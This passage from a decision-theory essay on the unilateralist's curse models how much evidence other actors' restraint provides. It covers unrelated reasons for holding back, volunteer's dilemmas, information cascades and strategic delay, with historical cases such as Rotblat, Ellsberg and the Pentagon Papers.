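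In those models, the more serious error is to convict an innocent person, which corresponds to missing a good initiative. So the improvement is not much comfort to someone mainly worried about bad initiatives going ahead.

Uncertainty about the prior is more harmful. In the 2024 paper, jurors know only a range for the probability of innocence before they see any evidence, and they again choose by the worst case. Fabrizi and colleagues found that the best strategy the jurors could share may not be an equilibrium, even though they all want the same thing. In some cases, the jury could make both kinds of error less often than it does in any equilibrium except the trivial one in which everybody votes to acquit. McLennan's result that a group with a common goal always has an equilibrium as good as its best plan therefore depends on its members having a definite prior.

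The reason goes back to the second step of the original argument. An actor that prepares for the worst case can't ignore the cases in which someone else goes ahead, as an actor with a single prior can, because what happens in those cases affects which prior in the range gives the worst result. The worst prior may also change with the actor's own choice. Ryan (2019), in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, finds that jurors who prepare for the worst case can't decide by supposing that their vote is decisive. Some do best to vote at random as a hedge against both possibilities.

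Large groups also remain a problem. Ryan proves that, leaving aside the trivial equilibrium, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant stays above a fixed minimum however many jurors there are. For potential unilateralists, this means that some good initiatives would always go undone. An actor can avoid the complications about the prior by reasoning from its best single estimate of it, but this doesn't solve the problem with large groups.

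## When others may be holding back for other reasons

So far, every actor that held back had weighed the initiative. Real actors also hold back because they lack money, a law stops them, or the idea never occurred to them. Such actors would hold back whether the initiative was good or bad.

The two-signal model can include them with one extra number. Suppose each of the other actors holds back for some unrelated reason with probability λ, and otherwise naively follows its signal. It then holds back from a bad initiative with probability λ + (1 − λ)p, and from a good one with probability λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of one actor's restraint. The table shows this ratio for signals that are right 75% of the time, and what happens to an actor whose own evidence made it 90% sure that the initiative is good if ten others hold back:

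| λ | Likelihood ratio of one actor's restraint | Ratio for ten actors | Remaining confidence that the initiative is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 59,049 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 29 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 4.2 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 84% |

The evidence weakens faster than λ rises. If half the actors have unrelated reasons for holding back, it takes the restraint of more than three actors to provide as much evidence as that of one naive actor, and if nine in ten do, it takes the restraint of 21.

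An actor can roughly estimate λ from how often the others usually act. In this model, half of all initiatives are good, so a naive actor with nothing else to stop it would carry out half of those open to it. If the others have carried out only one in twenty comparable initiatives, λ is probably about 0.9.

If the other actors also correct for the curse, each needs to hold back less when unrelated reasons sometimes prevent them from acting. In the symmetric equilibrium for five actors, each acts on 43% of its favourable signals. If each has a 50% chance of being held back by something else, those free to act should do so on 86% of their favourable signals, which gives 43% overall. Once this chance, λ, passes 0.57, the naive policy of acting on every favourable signal is an equilibrium, because the unrelated reasons already restrain the group enough.

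### When everyone holds back at once

The table treats λ as known and each actor's reasons as independent of the others'. But a single obstacle, such as a treaty or a material shortage, may affect everyone, and the actor may not know whether it exists.

Suppose it thinks that λ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, and that it is the same for all ten others. The average is 0.45. Putting that into the formula gives a ratio of 1.47 for each actor and about 46 for all ten, which would cut the actor's confidence from 90% to 16%. The correct calculation keeps the two possibilities apart:

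1. If the initiative is bad, all ten hold back with probability 5.6% when λ is 0 and 77.6% when it is 0.9. The average is 41.6%.
2. If the initiative is good, the probabilities are about one in a million and 45.9%. The average is 22.9%.
3. The likelihood ratio is 41.6/22.9, or 1.8.

The actor should therefore still be 83% sure that the initiative is good. All ten would hold back from only about 3% of initiatives if there were no obstacle, but from 62% if there were one. So when all ten hold back, the most likely explanation is an obstacle, which is not evidence about whether the initiative is good.

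Restraint by additional actors adds little evidence. The ratio is 1.65 for two actors and still 1.65 for six, because each further case of restraint raises the probability of an obstacle as well as that of a flaw in the initiative. If the obstacle would stop everyone, the ratio peaks at 1.47 for two actors and falls back towards 1 as the number grows, so restraint by ten actors is weaker evidence than restraint by two.

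Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in laboratory tests and police line-ups. In one example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. Their test gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, but 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test come out "British" nine times in ten wherever the pot was made. After five "British" results in a row, the archaeologists can be 95% sure that the pot is British. Further "British" results lower that probability towards 50%, because a long unbroken run is more likely to come from the additive. Similarly, if 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%.

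Gunn and colleagues also consider a hidden cause that is related to the truth. If 80% of the pots with the additive are British, the probability settles at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still works a little on those pots, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as results accumulate. The ten-actor example resembles this last case, because even when λ is 0.9, one actor in ten follows its signal. With fifty actors holding back, the ratio reaches 14.

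In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan uses this reasoning to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. Dewan supposes that a ruler may have captured the court, in which case every judge votes to convict whatever the evidence. With 23 judges who are each right 75% of the time and a 1% chance of capture, a unanimous vote to convict is only 1.13 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. With one dissenting vote the ratio is over ten billion, because a dissent rules out capture in this model.

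A potential unilateralist can't get this kind of reassurance, because the equivalent of a dissenting judge is another actor that goes ahead, and then the initiative has already happened. An actor's choice decides the outcome only when all the others hold back, which is when it has most reason to suspect a common cause. It has to look elsewhere for signs that the others decided for themselves. If several of them paid for studies, reached different estimates and then dropped the idea, an outside obstacle probably doesn't explain their restraint. If none of them ever discussed it, an obstacle or inattention is more likely.

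Dewan also stresses that capture pushes only toward conviction, because that is what rulers want. Outside influences on potential unilateralists are usually one-sided too. Carrying out an initiative takes money, permission and effort that holding back doesn't, so most accidents and obstacles lead to restraint.

### Unable, unaware or bound by law

Someone who can't carry out the initiative isn't an actor, but leaving such people out of the count can be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues explain why when they discuss who should vote on an initiative. Some people can't act only because they judged the initiative to be bad and stopped developing the means. Leaving them out would bias the vote towards those who liked the idea enough to prepare for it.

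The same bias affects an actor that counts only its present rivals. Suppose it is 90% sure that the initiative is good, and two other naive actors hold back. Its confidence should fall to 50%. If it then learns that two more organisations once had the capacity to act and gave it up because their own signals were unfavourable, its confidence should fall to 10%, but it should stay at 50% if they gave up that capacity because of a budget cut.

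People who never considered the initiative provide no evidence about it, but from outside they look the same as people who considered it and decided against it. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that the fission of uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger it, so an enormously powerful bomb might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He vowed to tell no one, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same. The lack of an announcement was evidence against making one only to the extent that other physicists had seen the implication and kept quiet.

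Rotblat's case also shows that restraint can go out of date. When war broke out, he decided that the likelihood of a German bomb project outweighed the danger, and he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Anyone who had kept quiet before the war had been judging a different question. Their earlier silence told him little about whether to speak once Germany might be building a bomb. (He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.)

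When a law or an agreement stops the others, the actor should treat the rule as one judgement, however many obey it. Suppose lawmakers ban 60% of bad initiatives and 20% of good ones. A ban then multiplies the odds that an initiative is bad by 3, and others' obedience adds no further evidence, whether ten actors obey or a thousand. For instance, a laboratory that stopped its experiments during the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research showed that it respected the agreement, but gave little evidence of how dangerous it thought those experiments were.

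How much evidence the ban itself provides depends on how it came about. Armstrong points out that states negotiating an agreement have to share information and estimates of the benefits, so the result may reflect far more evidence than any one of them has. A rule that officials wrote decades earlier for another purpose may reflect no such evidence. An actor may still have good reasons to obey a law that provides no evidence about the merits of acting.

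### Costs, standards of proof and values

Some actors think the initiative is probably good but hold back because they would bear the cost. Others hold back because they think causing harm is worse than missing a benefit. Either way, the actor demands more confidence before it acts, and the strength of its restraint as evidence depends on how much confidence it demands.

This is easiest to see in the earlier model where the initiative is worth +1 or −1 and estimates have normally distributed errors. Here is how much the restraint of one other actor reveals:

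| How sure the other actor must be that the initiative is good | Likelihood ratio of its restraint |
|---|---|
| 12% | 22 |
| 50% | 5.3 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 98% | 1.2 |

A reckless actor's restraint is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a very cautious actor's restraint is weak evidence because it would have held back anyway. An actor that faces prison for going ahead belongs near the bottom of the table, even if it is very public-spirited.

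Restraint by news organisations is often stronger evidence, because they gain by publishing first. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of journalists who know the name of a murder suspect whom the police haven't yet charged. Publishing the name may prejudice the trial, and a single outlet can release it. If several rival newspapers have the name and none prints it, an editor should give their restraint more weight than the same restraint from people who had nothing to gain by speaking.

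If the evidence can never meet the other actors' standard for acting, their restraint is not evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes this for the two-signal model. For example, it happens when signals are right 75% of the time and everyone else insists on being 80% sure before acting.

Different values are harder to allow for than different standards. The others' restraint is evidence about whether the initiative is good by their values, which may only partly overlap with the actor's. If the two sets of values agree on 80% of initiatives, the restraint of one naive actor has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of 3. At 50% agreement the ratio is 1, so the actor can ignore the restraint. If the values conflict more often than they agree, restraint counts in favour of going ahead. At 30% agreement, it is 1.5 times as likely if the initiative is good by the actor's values as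 if it is bad. For example, a committee deciding whether to publish evidence of fraud shouldn't be discouraged by the silence of the people who committed it.

### Waiting for someone else

People may also hold back from an initiative they know is good because they hope somebody else will carry it out. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* and *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) both use the standard version, in which everyone benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice. In the evacuation study, the volunteers are people leaving a building who might stop to rescue someone injured.

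Write U for the benefit to each person if somebody volunteers and K for the cost to a volunteer. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person must be indifferent between volunteering and waiting:

1. Volunteering gives U − K for certain.
2. Waiting gives U unless all N − 1 others also wait. If each waits with probability h, its expected value is U(1 − h^(N−1)).
3. Setting these equal gives h^(N−1) = K/U, so h = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).
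4. The chance that nobody volunteers is h^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, each of two people waits 10% of the time, each of five 56%, and each of twenty 89%. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 1% to 5.6% and then to 8.9%. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), both effects of a larger group are fairly robust to changes in the game. So adding actors makes it less likely that anyone acts, which is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in this game doubts that volunteering is worthwhile, so their restraint is no evidence against it.

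In most unilateralist situations, both problems are present. Suppose five actors have signals that are right 75% of the time, the initiative is worth +1 or −1 to everyone, and whoever carries it out loses 0.1. That loss lowers the symmetric equilibrium probability of acting on a favourable signal from 43% to 29%. The restraint of the four others now has a combined likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3, because some of them are only waiting for someone else to act. The group misses 30% of good initiatives, up from 14%, and carries out 31% of bad ones, down from 43%. Its average error rate rises from 28.8% to 30.5%.

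The cost also complicates the rule that an actor should consider only the cases in which its choice is decisive, because an actor that goes ahead bears the cost even when someone else's action makes its own unnecessary. In the example, conditional on the others holding back, an actor with a favourable signal is 61% sure that the initiative is good. Yet it is no better off going ahead than waiting, because there is a 53% chance that it would bear the cost of something another actor would have done.

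Experiments suggest that waiting is a particular problem for people who act only for the common good. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* tested the theory with a game in which people could help sooner or later, and found behaviour in line with the theory's predictions. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019), one player divided a pot of money among several others, only some of whom knew its size. If the pot was small, these insiders had a financial reason to reveal its size, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. If the pot was large, any reason to reveal it was altruistic.

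In the working-paper version, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) found that insiders who expected to gain money by speaking up didn't leave it to others, even though they could have gained more by doing so. But when only altruism could motivate them, the presence of other insiders severely reduced their willingness to speak up. If the experiment is a guide, the restraint of purely public-spirited actors is weaker evidence against acting than it looks, at least when they would lose something by acting.

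### When the number of actors is unknown

The correction depends on how many others could act, which an actor may not know. A journalist with a leaked document may have no idea whether two other outlets have it or twenty.

An actor that averages the possible numbers of others and treats the average as certain will be too cautious, for the same reason as when it averages λ. Suppose it thinks that no others and ten naive others are equally likely. If it assumes the average, five, their restraint has a likelihood ratio of 243, but if it allows for both possibilities, the ratio is only 1.06. An actor that supposes it is decisive should conclude that it is probably alone, because it is always decisive when there are no others and almost never when there are ten.

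The difference is smaller but still large in a less extreme example. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of being able to act, so that the number of others follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. If all of them are naive, the likelihood ratio is e^((2p−1)m). With 75% signals and an average of five others, this is 12. If nobody else goes ahead, an actor that was 90% sure should become 42% sure, compared with 3.6% if it knew there were exactly five others.

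This doesn't justify assuming that one is alone. The ratio still grows quickly with the expected number of others, reaching 148 when the actor expects ten. People can also easily underestimate how many others have had the same idea, especially if everyone who has had it keeps quiet. Rotblat was right to assume that others had thought of his.

### The Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg had access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. He leaked them to the press, revealing how hopeless the American military position was. Bostrom and colleagues present his case as a difficulty for their own view. Most of the people with the necessary security clearance presumably didn't think leaking the study would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have concluded that he should keep the study secret.

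They suggest solving this by widening the imaginary electorate, since many members of the public might have voted for the leak. This helps with the moral question of who should have a say, but it helps less with the evidence. Outsiders who hadn't read the study couldn't judge its contents, so Ellsberg could have learned little from their support about what the leak would do.

Asking why his colleagues held back gives a more direct answer. Suppose Ellsberg was 90% sure that the leak would do good and that thirty colleagues could have leaked the study. Their restraint would reduce his confidence to less than 0.1% if λ were 0.5, to 65% if it were 0.9, and to 87% if it were 0.98. His decision therefore depended on how many of them would have kept quiet whatever the study contained.

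Nearly all of Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have stayed silent even if they had thought the leak would do good. Leaking meant risking prosecution and the end of a career. Everyone with a clearance had a duty of secrecy, which covered useful disclosures as well as harmful ones, and some colleagues may have felt loyal to the people the study embarrassed. The same rules applied to all of them, so their unanimity is what a shared cause would produce. The secrecy rules do reflect a judgement that leaks are generally harmful, and Ellsberg should have given that judgement some weight, but as one piece of evidence rather than thirty.

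The restraint of Ellsberg's colleagues was weak evidence against leaking the study, so his decision depended on his own evidence and his view of the duty he was breaking. The account doesn't show that he was right to leak it. The same reasoning applies to a leak that is harder to defend. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

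The four governments' silence was also weak evidence against publishing, because a state wants to keep its weapon designs secret whether or not publishing them would be good for the world. But the staff themselves accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build hydrogen bombs. Discounting the governments' restraint would not have reduced that risk.

### Does history favour unilateralists?

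Many people now regarded as heroes acted against the views of nearly everyone around them. Ignaz Semmelweis pressed doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom in defiance of the law. If such people had deferred to the majority or taken others' inaction as a warning, the world would probably be worse. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection and concede that if we "backtest" their principle of conformity, which tells potential unilateralists to act less often, against history, it isn't at all clear that following it would have done more good than harm.

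"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives two main replies to the objection that unilateral action has done good in the past. First, the record may mislead, because people remember the unilateral actions that turned out well, and these may have been more spectacular than the failures but less common. Second, the curse can be real even if unilateral action has done good overall. If fear, deference and punishment used to suppress most independent action, a tendency to act too readily would have brought the amount of it closer to the right level.

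The model of unrelated restraint shows how the latter reply works. This table gives the error rates for five naive actors with 75% signals:

| λ | Misses a good initiative | Carries out a bad one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 76.3% | 38.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 48.7% | 29.1% |
| 0.57 | 14.4% | 43.3% | 28.8% |
| 0.75 | 35.4% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.7% | 11.9% | 39.8% |

As λ rises from 0 to 0.57, the group makes better decisions even though its members reason no better. Beyond that point, unrelated restraint does more harm than good. At 0.9, the group's main problem is that it misses two-thirds of good initiatives.

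If actors in that situation applied the usual correction for five actors and ignored λ, they would act on only 43% of their favourable signals. They would then miss 85% of good initiatives, and their average error rate would rise to 45.1%. The objection predicts this harm, but actors that allow for λ avoid it. They know that the others' restraint is weak evidence, so they act on every favourable signal. The objection is therefore a good argument against deferring to others whatever their reasons, but a much weaker one against treating their restraint as evidence.

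Unrelated reasons for restraint don't account for every historical case. Many of Semmelweis's colleagues not only failed to adopt his methods but argued against him, and an argument is harder to explain away than silence. He could fairly have said that their opinions rested on shared evidence and amounted to nearly one opinion, because they had learned the same mistaken theories of disease.

The past may also be a poor guide to λ today. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scholars before the Enlightenment faced strong pressure not to diverge from the Church's views, and that this pressure has since weakened. Scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first. If several ambitious rivals could have published a dangerous result and didn't, a researcher today has more reason to hesitate than a scholar whose contemporaries all feared the Church.

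Armstrong argues that society already restrains or makes use of much unilateral action, through regulators, courts and markets. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with small risks of disaster, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. One of his examples is leaded petrol, a kind of pollution that governments in the 1920s weren't equipped to catch, so nothing would later correct the designer's mistake. Another is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Armstrong notes that there is little data on such rare disasters, so people's estimates of the danger vary widely, which makes the curse worse.

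These areas also tend to have a low λ, at least as far as regulation is concerned. If no law forbids an initiative and the other actors would profit from it, their restraint is more likely to reflect doubts about its merits. Most successful rebels faced heavy pressure to conform, so their history is least relevant in these areas, where mistakes would be worst.

The greatest weakness of the discount is that each actor has to estimate λ for itself, and one that is keen to proceed can always decide that the others are just timid. Errors in these estimates bring back a version of the curse, since the actor that gives the others' restraint the least weight is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose five actors have signals that are 75% accurate and no unrelated reasons to hold back. If each has an even chance of wrongly believing that the others are mostly holding back for unrelated reasons, and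 so acts on every favourable signal, the group carries out 63% of bad initiatives instead of 43%. Its average error rate rises from 28.8% to 32.4%. An actor can partly guard against this by estimating λ from the others' conduct in earlier cases, before it forms a view of the current initiative.

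## When actors watch one another hold back over time

In most of the calculations so far, each actor chooses once, without seeing what the others do. But many initiatives stay open for years. If twenty states can spray aerosols, each can see every year that none has done so.

If delay does no harm and no new evidence arrives, actors who can watch one another hold back face the same problem as actors who each choose once. As long as nobody has acted, there is only one history to respond to, so each actor can settle its whole plan at the start, such as "act in year three if nobody has by then" or "never act". The outcome then depends only on whether anyone's plan ever leads to action. This extends the result of Dekel and Piccione, whose voters each have a single turn.

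Time matters when it adds something beyond the other actors' continued restraint. The order in which actors choose can determine who decides, and new evidence can arrive while they wait.

### Information cascades

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which people who choose one after another end up ignoring their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice does not depend on their private signal.

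Here is how a cascade starts in the two-signal model, with signals that are right 75% of the time. The actors choose in a known order, and each can see that the earlier ones considered the initiative and held back.

1. The first actor has only its own signal, so it acts if the signal is favourable. If it holds back, the others know that its signal was unfavourable, and the odds are 3 to 1 that the initiative is bad.
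2. If the second actor has a favourable signal, the two signals cancel out and it is indifferent. Suppose it then follows its own signal. If it holds back too, the odds are 9 to 1 against.
3. If the third actor has a favourable signal, the odds are still 3 to 1 against, so it holds back. It would also hold back with an unfavourable signal.
4. The others know this, so the third actor's restraint tells them nothing. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is the tenth.

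If ten naive actors hold back without seeing one another, the odds are 59,049 to 1 that the initiative is bad. If ten actors hold back in the cascade, the odds are only 9 to 1. When the initiative is good, there is a 6% chance that the first two actors both have misleading signals. About 75 of the next hundred actors would then have favourable signals, but none of them would act.

Even so, the group makes the wrong decision only 25% of the time, compared with 28.8% for five actors in the symmetric equilibrium. Because they choose in order, the first two follow their signals and the rest never act. This arrangement is one of the 31 equilibria described earlier.

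A cascade is harder to break in a unilateralist situation than in the original models. In those models, a public-spirited person could follow their own signal just to inform those who come later, without harming anyone else. A potential unilateralist can reveal a favourable signal this way only by carrying out the initiative.

Small differences in knowledge can start a cascade even sooner. If the first actor's signal is right 76% of the time and everyone else's 75%, the second actor should hold back if the first did, whatever its own signal, and so should all the others. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected judges from swaying the rest.

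Bounded evidence matters here too. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that people choosing in sequence eventually learn the truth if and only if there is no limit to how strong a signal can be. Without a limit, someone sooner or later gets a signal strong enough to outweigh everyone else's choices. Take the model in which the initiative is worth +1 or −1 and errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and suppose that each actor weighs its own estimate against the restraint it has seen. The first actor's restraint multiplies the odds against the initiative by 5.3, the third's by 1.7 and the tenth's by 1.13. So the tenth still adds something, though very little. All ten together give odds of about 89 to 1, and an eleventh actor would need an estimate above 2.2 to go ahead. (An actor that also allowed for the restraint of those still to come would start with a higher threshold.)

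Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish signals that are overwhelming only in extremely rare cases from signals that never are. They also describe a 2021 model by Chen, in which people don't know how accurate others' signals are and prepare for the worst case. Cascades can then form even when there is no limit on how strong signals can be, because each person fears that the people before them were very well informed.

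### Rational groupthink

An actor with years to decide can keep gathering evidence, but *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) shows that this ends mistaken restraint only very slowly.

In their model, every actor gets a new private signal in each period, chooses whatever looks best for that period, and then sees what all the others chose. The choice affects only the actor's own payoff, and it can choose differently next time. Harel and colleagues measure how fast the chance of a mistake shrinks in the long run. If a group shares its signals, this speed is proportional to its size. If its members see only one another's choices, the speed has an upper limit, which the table gives for normally distributed signals as a multiple of the speed of one actor alone:

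| Number of actors | Seeing only choices: speed is at most | Sharing signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Very many | 4 | no limit |

When n actors only watch one another, their actions convey at most a fraction 4/n of their private evidence. Four actors who share their signals therefore eventually make fewer mistakes than a million who only watch one another.

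Suppose that everyone at first mistakenly holds back from a good initiative. An actor should then go ahead only if its own evidence outweighs the evidence from everyone else's restraint, which grows stronger with every period in which nobody acts. The threshold for acting therefore keeps rising, but it can't rise too fast, because restraint from very cautious actors is weak evidence. It settles where these effects balance, as it does when everyone chooses only once.

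For normal signals, the bar for acting rises at (√n − 1)/(√n + 1) times the pace at which a typical actor's own evidence for a good initiative builds up. This is a third for four actors, a half for nine and 82% for a hundred. In a group of a hundred, an actor whose evidence is running 20% behind the typical pace will keep holding back, although it would have acted long ago on its own. Harel and colleagues prove that if a mistaken agreement to hold back lasts long enough, every actor's private evidence will almost certainly come to favour acting.

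The problem appears early as well. Harel and colleagues keep the total amount of new evidence per period fixed and divide it among more and more actors. If the actors shared that evidence, they would be right 84% of the time after one period and 99.9% after ten. If they only watch one another, everyone in a very large group almost certainly sticks with the first period's majority for all ten periods, so they are still right no more than 84% of the time.

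These actors care only about the current period, but Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, found a similar limit for actors with any degree of patience, regardless of who can see whom. This limit depends only on the distribution of the private signals.

In a unilateralist situation, by contrast, the first actor to go ahead decides the outcome for everyone. A good initiative then needs only one actor with strong enough evidence, but a bad one gets a new chance to go ahead every time somebody reconsiders. Suppose the initiative is worth −1 and each year an actor receives an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 1. If the actor considers the question once, after the first year, it acts by mistake 15.9% of the time. If it reconsiders every year and acts as soon as its average estimate is above zero, it eventually acts by mistake 20% of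 the time. With five naive actors, reconsidering raises the risk that at least one acts by mistake from 57.8% to 67%, somewhat as adding more actors would.

### Strategic delay

Actors may also hold back to see what others do. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale analysed this in 1994, and Ohio State University's lecture notes *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* explain their model. After a slump, some firms get the chance to make a risky investment. More firms get the chance if conditions have improved, so having it is a good sign. Each firm can invest immediately or wait to see how many others invest.

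For example, suppose two firms each get the opportunity to invest with probability 75% if conditions are good and 25% if they are bad. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. The investment costs 0.6 and returns 1 if conditions are good and nothing otherwise.

1. A firm with the opportunity is 75% sure that conditions are good. Investing immediately is worth 0.15 on average.
2. If the other firm always invests immediately when it can, waiting is better. Seeing it invest would raise the first firm's confidence to 90%, and seeing it do nothing would lower it to 50%, in which case the first firm would save its money. Waiting is worth 0.19, or 0.17 if a period's delay costs a tenth of the profit.
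3. If the other firm always waits, there is nothing to learn, so investing immediately is better.
4. In the symmetric equilibrium with that cost of delay, each firm with the opportunity invests immediately 89% of the time. Waiting is then worth exactly 0.15.

On average, each firm does no better than if it couldn't see the other. Chamley and Gale prove the general result that strategic delay cancels all the gains from learning. If neither firm invests in the first period, neither ever will, because a firm that has waited and seen no investment is only 56% sure that conditions are good.

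With many firms, investment stays very low for a period, then surges or collapses. If the firms are also patient, they almost never invest when they shouldn't, but they may all fail to invest when they should.

In a unilateralist situation there is no surge to join, since one actor is enough. Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *Biased Social Learning*, consider an opportunity that only one person can take, such as an invention that someone else might patent. They prove that if nobody else delays, an actor gains nothing by delaying, because either nothing happens in the meantime or the opportunity disappears. This doesn't hold for an initiative whose benefits everyone shares, because an actor that waits loses little if someone else goes ahead. If acting also requires a sacrifice, the actors are back in the volunteer's dilemma.

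Waiting helps when it brings evidence that doesn't depend on anyone acting. Suppose an actor is 60% sure that an initiative is good, and a study that is right 90% of the time will be ready next year. If a good initiative is worth +1 and a bad one −1, going ahead now is worth 0.2 on average, while waiting for the study and acting only if it is favourable is worth 0.5. The actor should wait unless a year's delay would destroy more than 60% of the initiative's value.

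Waiting does harm when each actor expects another to do the research. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, model two firms that can each delay an irreversible investment and rely on the other's research. In the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff, the two firms behave differently from each other, as in the earlier case of a single decider.

Keeping results secret can reduce this free-riding if actors can try something repeatedly on a small scale. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who take turns choosing whether to try a risky option. If the results are public, they try it too little. If each sees only whether the other tries it, they try it at least as much as when results are public, since continued trials may mean that the other has had a success. In equilibria where neither player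 randomises, they try it at least as often as would be best for both and at most twice as often. This applies to small field trials, but not to an initiative that takes a single irreversible step.

### When nobody sees the decisions not to act

In the cascade above, each actor knew how many others had considered the initiative and declined. Usually, actors can see only the decisions to act. Herrera and Hörner compare this to the position of a journal referee, who knows that a paper hasn't been published but not whether other journals have already rejected it.

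In this model, people discover an opportunity at random times. Those who find it later can see whether and when anyone has invested, but not who looked and decided against it. The longer nobody invests, the more likely it is that somebody has declined, so confidence in the opportunity falls steadily.

In the two-signal model, suppose that on average one new actor a year discovers that it could carry out the initiative. If the initiative is good, someone acts at a rate of 0.75 a year, and if it is bad, at 0.25 a year. After t years of silence, the odds against the initiative are therefore e^(0.5t) to 1:

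| Years without action | Chance that the initiative is good | Same, for an actor with a favourable signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 38% | 65% |
| 2 | 27% | 52% |
| 2.2 or more | 25% | 50% |

After 2.2 years, the silence exactly cancels a favourable signal. New actors then stop following their signals, so thirty years of silence is no stronger evidence than three. If a new actor arrived only once every five years, the silence would take eleven years to cancel a favourable signal.

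By that point the group's average error rate is 30.8%, the same as for a very large group of actors who correct for the curse without seeing one another. When everyone can see each decision, the rate is 25%. This is an argument for recording decisions not to act. Similarly, prominent medical journals publish company-sponsored drug research only if the company publicly registered the study at the start.

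According to Herrera and Hörner, hiding decisions not to invest can make outcomes better or worse on average. The effect depends on the ratio between how strongly a signal of exactly x favours investing and how strongly the news that a signal is above x does. If this ratio rises with x, hiding the decisions makes it more likely that someone invests, whether the investment is good or bad, and the average outcome is worse. If the ratio falls with x, hiding them makes it less likely that someone invests, again whether the investment is good or bad, and the average outcome is better. In either case, people eventually learn the truth if and only if signals are unbounded.

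Actors who don't know how many others have already had the chance to act should give less weight to the fact that no one has acted. In an experiment by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, reported in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, participants decided in turn whether to invest without knowing their place in the order. They knew how many others had invested but not how many had declined. In theory, cascades of not investing shouldn't occur, since a person who sees no investments may be early, but they occurred in the experiment.

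### What a long-unused option reveals

An actor considering an option that has been open for decades should ask how many others judged it independently, since the number of years matters little in itself. Ten naive actors who each declined without knowing about the others provide very strong evidence, but ten who watched one another decline provide only about as much as two. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the Two-Signal Principle. Choices made in sequence reveal less than two of the strongest possible signals would, or at most as much if indifferent people follow their own signals.

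The actor may also be unsure whether anyone else has considered the option. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that one other actor a year considers the option or that nobody ever does. The likelihood ratio of the silence then peaks at 1.33 after a little under three years. It falls back towards 1 because the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that nobody is considering the option, and the silence never outweighs a favourable signal.

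As Rotblat's case showed, old restraint also becomes weaker evidence when circumstances change. In the earlier cascade, two actors declined, leaving a 10% chance that the initiative is good. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a change that fully reopens the question, returning the initiative's chance of being good to 50%. After ten years, it has risen from 10% to 26%. An actor with a favourable signal is then 51% sure and should go ahead, even though no particular event has prompted the decision.

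New public evidence can end the silence much sooner. Suppose that, in the same cascade, a report that is right 80% of the time comes out in favour of the initiative. The odds against the initiative fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, and an actor with a favourable signal becomes 57% sure that it is good. If the actor had counted ten earlier refusals as ten separate judgements, it would have dismissed the report. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile because they rest on so little evidence that one modest new piece can overturn them. If the next actor to consider the initiative after the report still declines, that is new evidence against it, and the silence resumes.

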